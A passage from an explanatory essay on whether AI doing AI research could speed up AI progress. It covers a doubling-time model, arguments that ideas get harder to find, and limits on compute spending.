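*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. This fits the view that AI is weaker at judgement than at carrying out a plan.

Both tests are small, with one method and two questions, and the human baseline in Epoch's test is demanding. A published method is usually the one that worked after many ideas failed, so an ordinary researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short of it.

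*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that the framework behind Epoch's index could detect a rapid acceleration caused by AI doing AI research. The record score on the index has followed a straight line since September 2024, so any such effect has so far been too small to see, or something else has offset it.

### Whether research gets harder faster than AI improves

Automated research would not necessarily speed up without limit. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of AI software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, but that the next doubling needs *k* times as much research. If one doubling takes a time *T*<sub>n</sub>, the next takes:

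$$T_{n+1} = \frac{k}{2}\,T_n$$

If *k* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7 months. If *k* is 3, they take 18 and 27 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up in the first and slows down in the second.

With *k* at 1.5, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within four years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They expect obstacles to slow it long before then, making the curve S-shaped, but say nobody knows where those obstacles would begin.

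The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that sustained growth of this kind is unlikely because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a shortage of any one necessary input can delay the whole process. Computer chips are a standard example. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

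But an eighteenfold rise over about twenty doublings is only about 15% per doubling, which corresponds to a *k* of 1.15. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, progress would have accelerated. So research getting harder does not settle the question by itself, though AI software may become harder to improve than chips did.

Thorstad's point about necessary inputs is a bigger problem for the feedback argument. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and better software does not increase the number of computers. If twice as many researchers share the same computers, each has half as much computing power, and research may go much less than twice as fast. The value of *k* at which progress stops accelerating would then be lower than 2.

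### Limits on inputs

Spending on hardware cannot keep growing for long at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. Starting from $250 billion a year, it would exceed the world economy's current annual output, roughly $120 trillion, within seven years.

If spending levelled off while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of about elevenfold. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, progress would slow by almost 40%. They add that the computing cost of running a given AI system would still fall at least fourfold a year, so the number of AI researchers could keep growing for some time.

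Slower growth in spending, like a shortage of electricity, could coincidentally slow progress when AI systems reach human level. Each tenfold increase in effective compute would still bring the same gain in capability. But help from AI researchers could offset the slower growth in spending and keep progress on trend.
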